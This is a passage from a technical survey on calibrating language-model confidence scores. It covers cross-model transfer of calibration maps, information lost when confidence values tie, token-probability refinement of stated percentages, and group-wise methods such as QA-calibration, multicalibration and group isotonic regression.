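| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | −0.209 | −0.083 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | +0.189 | +0.213 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | −0.034 | −0.054 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | +0.242 | −0.011 |
| Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, GSM8K | −0.003 | −0.002 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | +0.458 | +0.658 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Qwen, GSMHard | −0.185 | −0.003 |
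| Qwen, GSMHard | Llama, GSMHard | −0.527 | −0.318 |

For a given model, a map fitted on the easier benchmark helps on the harder one because the raw scores are too high on both, but the correction is too small. Llama still has an ECE of 0.413 on GSMHard with the map fitted on GSM8K, compared with 0.064 with a map fitted on GSMHard. A map fitted on the harder benchmark, where mistakes are common, makes the model badly underconfident on the easier one.

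In the worst isotonic result, an ECE increase of 0.458, the map fitted on Qwen seems to have put all of Llama's GSM8K answers in one low block with a probability of about 0.20. Llama's ECE rose to 0.624, exactly 0.200 below its accuracy of 0.824, and giving every answer a probability of 0.20 would also produce the reported Brier score of 0.534. Qwen's scores are almost all indistinguishable from 1, while Llama's average about 0.99. A normal score for Llama is therefore lower than nearly any score in Qwen's calibration set, where the few answers that scored so low were mostly wrong.

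Temperature scaling did even worse in the same case. Llama's ECE rose to 0.824, equal to its accuracy, because the outputs were close to zero. The temperature of 3.90 suited Qwen's extremely concentrated token probabilities, but it spread Llama's probability over so many tokens that almost none was left on the answer tokens. Using a single parameter therefore does not generally protect against failure when the scores come from a different model, though temperature scaling did much less harm when Qwen's GSMHard map was applied to GSM8K.

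Khan and Misri found a milder version of the problem without changing the model. Their temperatures gave an average ECE of 0.073 when the calibration and test questions came from the same seven collections, and 0.099 when they held out one whole collection for testing. When they repeated this on 33 versions of the model, refitting the temperatures helped 31 with a random split but only 21 with a whole collection held out. They also cite Teke, who found that temperature scaling improved a Turkish model's calibration on the development questions but raised its smoothed ECE from 0.027 to 0.045 on new customer-support questions.

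## What is lost when confidence collapses into a few values?

When a calibrator gives many answers the same probability, a user can no longer rank those answers by confidence. The probability can still be right for the group, so the ECE doesn't reflect this loss. The loss matters most for a system that answers only the questions it is most confident about.

Confidence collapses into a few values for three reasons. Histogram binning with B bins has at most B outputs, no matter how many labels the researcher collects. Isotonic regression has no fixed number of outputs, but PAV, the algorithm that fits it, merges neighbouring answers whose labels are out of order. Many scores also have only a few distinct values before calibration, which is the hardest case to fix.

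### Scores that start out coarse

The main example is confidence that a model states as a percentage. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked Qwen3-32B to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and to state its confidence. The model used only eight values, from 60% to 98%, and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. Averaged over four datasets, the five most common values made up 92% of its stated confidences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved similarly.

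As with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the repeated percentages make some edges of uniform-mass bins coincide, which leaves bins empty. Even with two bins, the split is ambiguous because the single cut falls at 95%. If each bin includes its upper boundary, the lower bin holds every answer except those at 98%. If each bin includes its lower boundary, the answers at 95% move to the upper bin, and the lower bin holds only 40% of the answers. Two programs could therefore fit very different calibrators to the same data with the same number of bins.

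Recalibration can relabel these groups of tied answers or merge them, but it can't split them.

Suppose a user wants the film-review labels to be 98% accurate. Rejecting every answer below 90% confidence removes 23.6% of the answers and leaves an accuracy of 97.9%, just short of the target. The next available threshold, 95%, removes 39.7% and leaves an accuracy of 98.7%. These figures imply that about 140 answers had a stated confidence of exactly 90%, so the user has to reject roughly 133 correct answers to remove about seven wrong ones.

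### What ties cost on the twelve answers

Three-bin histogram binning gives the twelve answers only two confidence values, 0.25 and 0.75, because the upper two bins have the same accuracy. These values are perfectly calibrated on those answers, but the AUROC falls from 27/35 = 0.77 to 25.5/35 = 0.73.

The drop depends on how many pairs become ties and how well the raw score ordered them. Suppose that a fraction f of all pairs of a right and a wrong answer end up with the same output, and that the raw score had ordered a fraction a of those pairs correctly. If the other pairs keep their order, the AUROC falls by

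f × (a − ½).

Here 15 of the 35 pairs become ties, and the raw score had ordered nine of those 15 correctly. AUROC counts a tie as half correct, so it falls by 0.43 × (0.60 − 0.50) = 0.04. Using more bins usually reduces AUROC much less. If ten bins tie a tenth of the pairs, and the raw score had ordered 55% of those correctly, AUROC falls by only 0.005.

Ties can harm selective answering more than that figure shows. Suppose a system may answer only the 30% of questions it is most confident about, so at most three of the twelve. The three answers with the highest raw scores, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99, are all right. After three-bin histogram binning, eight answers tie for the highest score, and six of those are right. The system can answer all eight and exceed its limit, answer none, or choose three at random.

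| Map | Distinct outputs | AUROC | Expected accuracy of the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 12 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Isotonic regression | 5 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Three-bin histogram | 2 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Constant 7/12 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

How much is lost depends on where the limit falls. With ten uniform-mass bins and no ties, a 30% limit would cause no problem, because the top three bins hold exactly 30% of the answers. A 5% limit would split the top bin.

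Ties also distort a common way of scoring selective answering. The accuracy-rejection curve plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the fraction rejected, with accuracy set to 1 by convention when all answers are rejected. Ties leave only a few thresholds, so a researcher must decide how to fill in the curve between them. Joining the points with straight lines assumes that accuracy improves steadily between thresholds. A user who can only move the threshold instead sees accuracy stay constant until the next one, as in a step curve.

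On the twelve answers, this choice reverses the ranking. With straight lines, the area under the curve is 0.81 for the three-bin map and 0.80 for the raw scores, so binning appears to help. With steps, the area is 0.69 for the three-bin map and 0.78 for the raw scores. Most of the false gain comes from the line drawn from an accuracy of 0.75 up to the conventional 1, even though no threshold separates the top eight answers.

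Merdjanovska and colleagues found the same reversal in real data. Of the five confidence scores they compared for Qwen3-32B, agreement among four samples came first with straight lines (0.808) and last with steps (0.683), while the probability of the label's token scored 0.723 with both. They recommend steps. Between two thresholds, a system that breaks ties at random can do slightly better than the steps, but it still falls short of the straight line as long as higher outputs are more accurate.

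### When the lost detail doesn't matter

The top three answers may all be correct by luck. If the order within the top eight were random, both wrong answers would still fall outside the top three 36% of the time. The example therefore shows how ties lose information, but it is weak evidence that they lose much from these particular scores.

The merges are easier to justify with isotonic regression than with histogram binning. As Berta and colleagues point out, isotonic regression deletes only thresholds that lie off the convex hull of the ROC curve, which no user needs on the calibration set. Histogram binning can delete useful thresholds, such as the one between 0.93 and 0.95 in the example.

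A user with one fixed threshold needs only two confidence levels, one above it and one below, as long as the bins divide the answers in the right place. If releasing a wrong answer and withholding a right one are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. The three-bin map then releases the top eight answers and makes three mistakes, and no threshold on the raw scores does better. With the earlier penalties of 4 and 1, the threshold is 0.8. The same map then withholds everything, for a total penalty of 7, while the best threshold on the raw scores gives a total of 4. A histogram that suits one user can be poor for another, which is a problem for a provider that doesn't know its users' penalties.

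Using few confidence levels also keeps the remaining calibration error measurable, which is why scaling-binning bins its fitted curve. Berta and colleagues note that weather forecasters usually keep to the eleven values 0%, 10%, …, 100%, which has the same advantage.

### Comparing maps by the decisions they support

A user's losses depend on the threshold, so comparing two maps properly means considering every threshold. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* does this, starting from an idea David Blackwell published in the 1950s. One calibrated map is more informative than another if people who act on its probabilities do at least as well in every decision problem, whatever the actions and payoffs.

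It isn't necessary to check every problem separately. For each threshold t, let

S(t) = average of max(t − p, 0),

where p is the output for each answer. One calibrated map is more informative than another exactly when its S(t) is at least as high at every t. Calibrated maps of the same answers all have the same average output, so a higher S(t) means that the outputs are more spread out, which is a version of sharpness. The three maps below are all calibrated on the twelve answers.

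| Map | S(0.25) | S(0.50) | S(0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 7/12 | 0 | 0 | 0.167 |
| Three-bin histogram | 0 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.021 | 0.083 | 0.229 |

The same order holds at all other thresholds, so on these answers isotonic regression is more informative than the three-bin histogram, which is more informative than the constant. Many pairs of maps cannot be ranked this way, because each is better for some users.

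The difference in total penalty between two maps is proportional to their difference in S. At t = 0.8, S is 0.05 higher for isotonic regression than for the three-bin map. Multiplying 0.05 by 5 (the sum of the two penalties) and by the twelve answers gives 3, the difference between the total penalties of 7 and 4.

The paper also defines an informativeness gap, the largest average advantage that one map can have over another in any decision problem. To fix the scale, it considers only problems where each action's payoff differs by at most 1 between right and wrong answers. For calibrated maps, the gap is twice the largest difference in S. The largest difference between isotonic regression and the three-bin map is 0.0625, at t = 0.75, so isotonic regression has a gap of 0.125 over the three-bin map. The gap in the other direction is zero.

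Raw scores are not calibrated, so their S has to include a correction for the difference between outputs and labels. The corrected S is the sum of t − y over all answers with an output of at most t, divided by n. On the twelve answers, recalibration helps most users a lot and hurts a few slightly. The three-bin map has a gap of 0.23 over the raw scores, because users with thresholds just below 0.70 release too many wrong answers if they trust the raw scores. The raw scores have a gap of 0.035 over the three-bin map, at a threshold of 0.93, where they still pick out the top three answers.

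This gap is easier to estimate than the ECE of a continuous map. Estimating it to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² labelled predictions from each map, ignoring logarithmic factors, and requires no choice of bins.

### What the comparison found

The same paper tested six calibrators on forecasts by GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Qwen-Plus. The models gave probabilities for weather and Bitcoin events, such as rain on a given day. The researchers fitted each calibrator on 45% of the data and used the other 55% to measure the gap of the raw forecasts over the recalibrated ones. A large gap means recalibration seriously harmed at least one possible user.

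Temperature scaling did the most harm, followed by histogram binning, and scaling-binning did the least. BBQ, isotonic regression and Platt scaling fell in between and were hard to tell apart at small gaps. The gap exceeded 0.05 in nearly half of cases for temperature scaling and in roughly 30% for histogram binning, often even though ECE had fallen.

Collapse alone can't explain this ranking. Temperature scaling did worst even though it keeps every distinction in the raw forecasts, and scaling-binning did best with only a few output values. A calibration map can also harm users by moving outputs to the wrong side of users' decision thresholds, and a single temperature has little control over where that happens. Histogram binning probably did worse than scaling-binning more because of noise in its label averages than because of its number of levels.

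The results also measure only harm, so a calibrator that greatly helps most users but hurts a few by slightly more than 0.05 looks bad. The ranking may not apply to confidence scores for a model's answers, because the forecasts were of events, not of whether the model itself was right.

Adding a penalty for lost informativeness when fitting the temperature reduced the harm at every tolerance tested. The same penalty helped Platt scaling at only some of them.

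### Putting the order back

The easiest way to break ties that the calibrator created is to keep the raw score. The system ranks answers by calibrated probability and orders tied answers by raw score. In the three-bin example, this again selects the answers at 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95. However, the calibrated value of 0.75 describes all eight tied answers together. If a higher raw score within that group means an answer is more likely to be right, the three selected answers are right more than 75% of the time, but the user doesn't know how much more.

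*Mix-n-Match* (Zhang et al., 2020) builds the tie-break into isotonic regression by adding a tiny multiple of the raw score to the fitted values, so that the map always rises. With a multiple of 0.001, the answers at 0.88, 0.90 and 0.93 would get 0.66755, 0.66757 and 0.66760 instead of 0.66667 each. The probabilities hardly change, but the answers return to their original order, including its mistakes, and the AUROC on the twelve answers falls from 0.84 back to 0.77.

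Adding a slope to the isotonic map gives every score a different output, so no distribution-free guarantee can apply to the new map directly. This matters little, because subtracting the slope recovers the isotonic outputs and any bounds on them.

*Mix-n-Match* added the slope to stop calibration from changing which class an image classifier ranks first. The method also fits one map to all the classes instead of one per class, which probably matters more for the ECE. In *Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration*, Tomani, Cremers and Buettner (2021) found that the strictly increasing version had a lower ECE than ordinary isotonic regression in eight of nine combinations of dataset and classifier. On ImageNet, its ECE averaged 0.034 over five classifiers, against 0.069 for ordinary isotonic regression. But ordinary isotonic regression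 had to fit 1,000 maps from 12,500 ImageNet images, about 12 for each class. Calibrating a language model's confidence that its answer is correct takes only one map with either method, so researchers should not expect a similar gain.

For right-or-wrong labels, the ROC-regularised isotonic regression of Berta and colleagues is identical to ordinary isotonic regression and produces the same ties. It extends isotonic regression to three or more classes by repeatedly splitting the space of probability vectors into smaller regions and rejecting any split that would break the ordering of the original predictions. This could suit a multiple-choice question where the calibrator has to adjust the probabilities of all the options together. The method is intended for small numbers of classes, and the tests covered only three and four.

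Another approach is to keep the number of bins small but place the edges better. *Multi-Class Uncertainty Calibration via Mutual Information Maximization-based Binning* (2020), by Patel and co-authors, chooses edges that preserve as much information as possible about the label. Mutual information measures how much knowing the bin reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right. For the twelve answers, the three equal bins provide 0.17 bits. Raising the upper edge so that the answer at 0.93 falls in the middle bin gives outputs of 0.25, 0.60 and 1, which increases the information to 0.30 bits and the AUROC to 0.81. This edge looks good partly because it was chosen using the labels, as the blocks of isotonic regression are.

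Patel and co-authors' results for a classifier with 80.33% accuracy show the trade-off between fine outputs and reliable ones:

| Bins | ECE, 1,000 calibration examples | ECE, 5,000 calibration examples | Top-five accuracy, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw) | 0.0357 | 0.0357 | 95.10% |
| 10 | 0.0156 | 0.0107 | 94.59% |
| 20 | 0.0234 | 0.0133 | 94.98% |
| 50 | 0.0320 | 0.0219 | 95.06% |

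Top-five accuracy is the share of cases where the right class is among the five that the classifier ranks highest. Using ten bins lowers it by half a percentage point, probably because classes that fall in the same bin tie. Using 50 bins recovers nearly all of that loss, but with 1,000 examples it also loses most of the improvement in ECE. Combining the bins with a Gaussian process, which fits a smooth curve, kept the ECE at 0.0153 with 50 bins and 1,000 examples. Scaling-binning also combines binning with a smooth fitted curve.

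### Getting a finer score

None of these methods helps when the raw scores are tied. Separating the answers then requires a score with more distinct values, which the model's token probabilities can often provide.

When a model writes "95", it has also assigned probabilities to the other digits it could have written. Merdjanovska and colleagues use them to replace the stated number with an average,

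Σ 10d × P(tens digit is d) + Σ d × P(units digit is d),

where both sums run over the digits d from 0 to 9. Suppose the model gave the tens digit 9 a probability of 0.8 and 8 a probability of 0.2, then gave the units digit 5 a probability of 0.7 and 8 a probability of 0.3. The score is 88 + 5.9 = 93.9. Another answer with the same stated 95% but a probability of 0.95 on the 9 and 0.05 on the 8 would score 95.4, so the two answers no longer tie.

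With Qwen3-32B, this raised the number of distinct scores from at most 12 per dataset to at least 630. On the film reviews, a user could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%. Averaged over the four datasets, the area under the stepped accuracy-rejection curve rose from 0.713 to 0.736. The method took no more computation than asking for a percentage in the usual way. Averaging the percentages from four separate samples did about as well (0.734) but took four times as much computation.

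The extra values added less information than their number suggests, raising the AUROC only from 0.661 to 0.670. Asking the model for its two best guesses with a probability for each gave a higher AUROC, 0.689, although 93% of those scores fell on five values. The extra values barely changed the ECE (0.235 before, 0.234 after), so the finer score still needs a calibrator, but uniform-mass bins can now divide it properly.

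The method requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. It also assumes that each digit is a separate token, and it treats the two digits as independent, although a model that chose its units digit after writing a 9 might have chosen differently after an 8. Merdjanovska and colleagues accept this error because the tens digit has most of the influence on the score. A stated 100% doesn't fit the two-digit formula, so a model like Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually states 100, would need a different range. Merdjanovska and colleagues also tried a scale from 0 to 9. The stated values were just as repetitive, but a single digit avoids both the independence assumption and the problem with 100.

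## Can one map serve every kind of question?

A single map can be calibrated on average and still be wrong on every topic. Suppose half the answers scored 0.8 are about geography, where 95% of them are right, and half are about law, where 65% are right. Overall, 80% are right, so a calibrator fitted on both topics outputs 0.80, which is 0.15 too low for geography and 0.15 too high for law. More labelled answers would not reduce these errors, because they would only make 0.80 a more precise estimate of the overall accuracy.

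The error matters to anyone who acts on the output. With the earlier penalties of 4 for releasing a wrong answer and 1 for withholding a right one, 0.80 is exactly the threshold for release. For 50 geography answers and 50 law answers, the expected total penalty is 80 whether the user releases everything or withholds everything. A user who knew the accuracy on each topic would release the geography answers and withhold the law answers, reducing the expected penalty to 42.5.

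Separate maps for the two topics would also stay better calibrated if the mix of questions changed. If law grew from half of these answers to four fifths, the shared map's output of 0.80 would be 0.09 too high on average, while the separate maps' outputs would still be correct.

### A histogram for each group of similar questions

Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, use the same accuracies of 95% and 65% to motivate a stricter definition of calibration. A confidence score is QA-calibrated if, in every group of questions and answers, a fraction p of the answers given confidence p is correct. With only one group, this is ordinary calibration.

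Their method finds the groups automatically, then fits a histogram in each:

1. Convert the text of each question and answer into 768 numbers with DistilBERT, a small language model that gives similar texts similar numbers.
2. Split the texts at the median of one of these numbers, split each half at the median of another, and continue to a chosen depth. The result is a kd-tree, and a depth of d gives up to 2^d parts.
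3. Within each part, fit histogram binning with uniform-mass bins that hold at least b labelled answers each.
4. For a new answer, find its part, then output the accuracy of the bin that contains its score.

The first two steps don't need correctness labels, so they can use ungraded answers. A new answer outside the tree's range goes to a histogram fitted on the whole calibration set.

Small parts have too few labels for reliable histograms. Manggala and colleagues therefore also adapt scaling-binning, which replaces the labels in each bin with probabilities from a fitted curve. In part g, the curve is

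σ(a + a_g + (b + b_g)s),

where a and b are common to all parts, while a_g and b_g let part g differ. The fit pulls a_g and b_g towards zero, most strongly in parts with few labels. This is called partial pooling. A part with hundreds of labels gets nearly its own curve, and a part with five gets nearly the common one. Half of the calibration set fits the curves and the other half determines the bins.

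### What the theorem promises

The guarantee extends the one for ordinary histogram binning. If every bin holds at least b labels, n labels can fill at most n/b bins across all the parts. Applying the union bound to all of these bins gives

ε = √( ln(2n/(bα)) / (2(b − 1)) ).

With probability at least 1 − α, every output in every part is within ε of the true accuracy for that part. The theorem assumes that no scores are tied and that every part has at least b labels. With 1,000 labels and α = 0.1, an ε of 0.1 requires about 225 labels per bin, which allows only four bins in total, however many groups there are.

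For the scaling-binning version, the bound adds a term ν for the error of the fitted curve. The paper defines ν by averaging over the parts, which is too weak. In the geography and law example, a common curve that outputs 0.80 has a ν of zero by that definition but is wrong by 0.15 in both topics. The bound is safe only if ν limits the curve's error within every part, and the researcher has to estimate that limit from other labelled answers.

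### How QA-calibration performed

Manggala and colleagues tested Mistral and Gemma on five question sets with 4,835 to 20,320 questions each. The models output their confidence as either a number or a phrase from a list. The researchers used Llama 3.1 to check whether each answer agreed with the reference. They split the data at random eight times, each time using 20% to build the tree, 60% to fit the calibrators, 10% to tune them and 10% to test them.

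The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy within the parts, averaged over both models and both ways of stating confidence.

| Calibrator | MMLU | SciQ | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw scores) | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Histogram binning, one map | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Scaling-binning, one map | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Platt scaling, one map | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Histogram binning in each part | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
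| Scaling-binning in each part, common curve | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Scaling-binning in each part, partial pooling | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

Working within parts appears to help a lot, but the single histogram does so badly that its results are hard to explain. If a map is calibrated overall, its average gap within parts cannot exceed 0.5, and it gets close to 0.5 only if the answers in almost every part are all right or all wrong. Separate histograms would then have had errors near zero on SciQ instead of 0.21. Noise from parts with few test answers may have inflated the figures.

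The other is that the common curve has the lowest error on SciQ and TriviaQA. This curve gives nearly the same output to two answers with the same score, whichever parts they belong to, so it could not fix the geography and law example. Most of the improvement over a single histogram therefore can't come from learning that some topics are harder than others.

The paper also measures selective answering, using the area under a curve of accuracy against the confidence threshold. On MMLU, this area averages 0.28 with partial pooling, 0.26 for the raw scores and 0.14 for Platt scaling. But Platt scaling with a positive slope doesn't change the order of the answers. The area drops because the recalibrated outputs are lower and few of them pass the high thresholds, so differences in area are weak evidence of how well the methods rank answers.

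### Groups that overlap

A kd-tree puts each question in exactly one part, but a calculus question can belong both to a group of mathematics questions and to a group of questions above school level. Multicalibration requires calibration within each of several groups, which can overlap. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) applies it to language model answers. The paper forms groups by clustering the questions or by asking the model yes-or-no questions, such as whether a prompt is ambiguous. The yes-or-no groups are easier to interpret, but they require extra model calls for every new answer.

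Fitting each group separately doesn't work here, because one answer would get several different outputs. The basic algorithm instead makes one correction at a time:

1. Round the scores to a grid, such as multiples of 0.05.
2. For every group and every output value, compute the gap between output and accuracy.
3. Find the group and output value for which the squared gap, times the share of all answers affected, is largest.
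4. Shift those answers to their accuracy, round again, and repeat until the remaining errors are small enough.

The following invented example has 400 answers, 100 of each kind, all scored 0.80. The two groups are mathematics and advanced questions.

| Kind of question | Accuracy | Start | After 1 correction | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced mathematics | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
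| School mathematics | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Other advanced | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Other school | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The algorithm first lowers the confidence of all mathematics answers to their average accuracy of 0.65. Among the answers at 0.65, the advanced ones are right only half the time, so it lowers their confidence to 0.50. The confidence of the school mathematics answers is then too low, so the third correction raises it. The non-mathematical school questions belong to neither group, so their confidence stays 0.10 too low.

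Each correction lowers the Brier score on the calibration set, so the process has to end. It stops when, for every group, the average squared gap times the group's share of the answers is below a tolerance α. This rule allows much larger gaps in small groups than in large ones. With α = 0.005, the typical gap can be up to 0.1 in a group containing half the answers, but up to 0.5 in a group containing 2% of them.

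The algorithm also overfits, because later corrections often involve very few labels. To prevent this, Detommaso and colleagues correct all of a group's answers above or below some output value, instead of only those at that value, and fit a two-parameter curve to them instead of shifting them all by the same amount. Their version stops when the next correction would affect too few answers, or when the Brier score on separate validation data stops falling.

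### Small gains over a single map

Detommaso and colleagues tested these methods on four open models and six question sets. Their confidence score was the probability that the model assigned to "true" when asked to check its own answer. The table shows Brier scores averaged over the models. "Group shifts" is a simpler method, a logistic regression that adds one fitted number to the confidence score for each group an answer belongs to. It makes average confidence match accuracy in each group, but not necessarily at each confidence level.

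| Calibrator | BigBench | MMLU | OpenBookQA | TruthfulQA | MathQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw scores) | 0.324 | 0.305 | 0.261 | 0.476 | 0.377 | 0.280 |
| Histogram binning, one map | 0.244 | 0.230 | 0.236 | 0.204 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| Two-parameter curve, one map | 0.246 | 0.228 | 0.236 | 0.204 | 0.173 | 0.201 |
| Group shifts | 0.243 | 0.224 | 0.235 | 0.205 | 0.173 | 0.198 |
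| Multicalibration, basic | 0.259 | 0.252 | 0.252 | 0.305 | 0.190 | 0.208 |
| Multicalibration, improved | 0.242 | 0.225 | 0.236 | 0.202 | 0.173 | 0.197 |

Recalibrating with a single map gives almost all of the improvement. The best grouped method beats the better single map by at most 0.004, and basic multicalibration is worse than plain histogram binning on every dataset. On MathQA, always outputting the average accuracy, about 22%, would also score 0.173, so none of the methods separates right answers from wrong ones there.

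Larger improvements within topics might not show up in the Brier score, so Detommaso and colleagues also measured the squared calibration error in each of 16 MMLU topics. For this test, they formed the groups from the model's answers to yes-or-no questions. Averaged over the topics, the error was 0.091 for the raw scores, 0.032 for a single histogram, 0.027 for a single curve and 0.023 for improved multicalibration. Multicalibration beat the single curve in all 16 topics, so the groups were useful, but the single curve alone removed 70% of the average error. In the "miscellaneous" topic, multicalibration left a larger error than the raw scores had, 0.030 against 0.026.

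The group shifts deserve more attention, despite their modest results, because they matched improved multicalibration to within 0.003 on every dataset with a single regression and one extra parameter per group.

### Isotonic regression within groups

*Calibrating Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Summarization* (Liu, Brahma and Henao, 2026) introduces group isotonic regression binning (GIRB), which fits a separate isotonic map in each group. GIRB clusters texts by their embeddings, such as those from DistilBERT, then runs PAV in each cluster and interpolates between the resulting blocks. Despite the name, the researcher doesn't choose any bins.

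GIRB is mainly meant to predict the quality of summaries rather than correctness. A language-model evaluator rates each summary from 0 to 1 for qualities such as completeness or conciseness, and a cheaper model predicts the rating. A calibrated output of 0.85 means that summaries with this output have an average rating of 0.85, not that 85% of them are good.

Calibrating to ratings also takes fewer labeled examples than calibrating to correctness. If ratings have an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 90 of them has a standard error of about 0.01. Right-or-wrong labels with the same average have a standard deviation of 0.4, so the same precision would require 16 times as many examples. Liu and colleagues could therefore use 256 clusters, with about 90 calibration summaries in each. The ECE was 0.114 before calibration, 0.065 with separate histograms for each cluster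 and 0.058 with GIRB. The difference between the last two is smaller than the reported spread of the results.

In a smaller test, Liu and colleagues used human ratings of faithfulness as the target. GIRB again improved calibration but was less accurate on individual items, lowering the ECE from 0.017 to 0.007 while raising the mean squared error from 0.052 to 0.060. Separate histograms lowered both.

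The paper also applied GIRB to correctness labels on MMLU, with two models and two ways of asking for confidence. Of the eight methods compared, including the raw scores, GIRB had the lowest Brier score in all four cases and the lowest error within groups in three. Platt scaling, fitted once for all questions, had the lowest ECE in all four cases according to the summary table, but according to the text, scaling-binning did.

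### What groups cost in labels

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 labels, divides them equally among ten groups and uses five bins in each, so that every bin holds 20 labels. At 80% accuracy, the standard error of a bin's estimated accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20) = 0.09, compared with 0.03 for five bins shared by all the questions. The theorem's guaranteed ε is 0.43, which is too large to be useful. Reducing the standard error to 0.03 again would take 10,000 labels.

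Equal groups are also the best case. A topic that makes up 2% of the questions has only 20 labels, or four per bin, which gives a standard error of 0.20.

With 20 labels per bin, separate histograms are therefore better than a single map only for groups whose accuracy differs from the map's estimate by more than about 0.09. Geography and law, which differ by 0.15, would qualify. A group that differs by 0.05 would need more than 64 labels per bin, and one that differs by 0.02 would need more than 400.

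The simplest remedy is to use fewer bins. With two bins per group, each bin holds 50 labels and the standard error falls to 0.06. If accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.9 across the scores in each group, the calculation behind the cube-root rule also gives about two bins for 100 labels. With one bin per group, the standard error is 0.04, but the calibrator outputs the topic's average accuracy for every confidence score.

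Pooling each bin towards the overall map keeps more of the detail. Let p̂ be the overall map's output for scores in a bin, and let k of the bin's n_b answers be right. The pooled output is

(k + m·p̂) / (n_b + m),

which is the smoothing formula for small bins with the overall map in place of the overall accuracy. If 13 of 20 law answers are right and the overall map gives 0.80, then m = 10 gives 21/30 = 0.70. With 130 right out of 200, the same m gives 0.66.

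The best m depends on how much groups differ. If their accuracies typically differ from the overall map by τ, the expected squared error is smallest when m = p(1 − p)/τ². At 80% accuracy (p = 0.8), the best m is about 7 when τ is 0.15 and 64 when τ is 0.05. The table compares typical errors when each bin has 20 labels, ignoring noise in the overall map.

| Typical difference between groups and overall map | Overall map only | Separate bins | Pooled |
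|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Pooling is never much worse than the better of the two alternatives, so a researcher who doesn't know whether groups matter loses little by trying it. In practice τ is unknown, but the researcher can use the Brier score on held-out labels to choose m.

Fitting a parametric curve in each group also needs fewer labels. Platt scaling fits two numbers from the group's 100 labels, which gives a typical error of about 0.06. Using a common slope and fitting only a separate shift for each group reduces the error to about 0.04 and still uses the confidence score. This assumes that topics differ mainly in their overall accuracy and that the common curve has the right shape. The results for group shifts suggest that these assumptions are reasonable, at least for the models and question sets in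 that experiment.

### Differences that groups miss

A group can mix easy and hard questions, such as anatomy questions that the model answers with 90% accuracy and dosage questions that it answers with 50%. Finer groups would separate them but leave fewer labels in each.

Automatic grouping may also sort questions by something other than difficulty. Manggala and colleagues show examples from three parts of their tree for OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. One part is mostly about water and another about animals, but the third seems to collect questions with a similar sentence structure. Grouping by sentence structure improves calibration only if the model's accuracy varies with it.

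A topic missing from the calibration set is harder to detect. Questions on that topic can fall inside an existing part of the tree and receive a high confidence score based on answers about other topics. The fallback for answers outside the tree's range applies only to texts with unusual embeddings. Prompts designed to mislead the model pose a similar problem, and Detommaso and colleagues warn that their guarantees do not cover them.

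If a topic has no labels, pooling uses the overall map for it. If the labelled topics typically differ from that map by 0.15, the unlabelled one will probably differ by at least as much, because topics that nobody thought to sample are often unusual.
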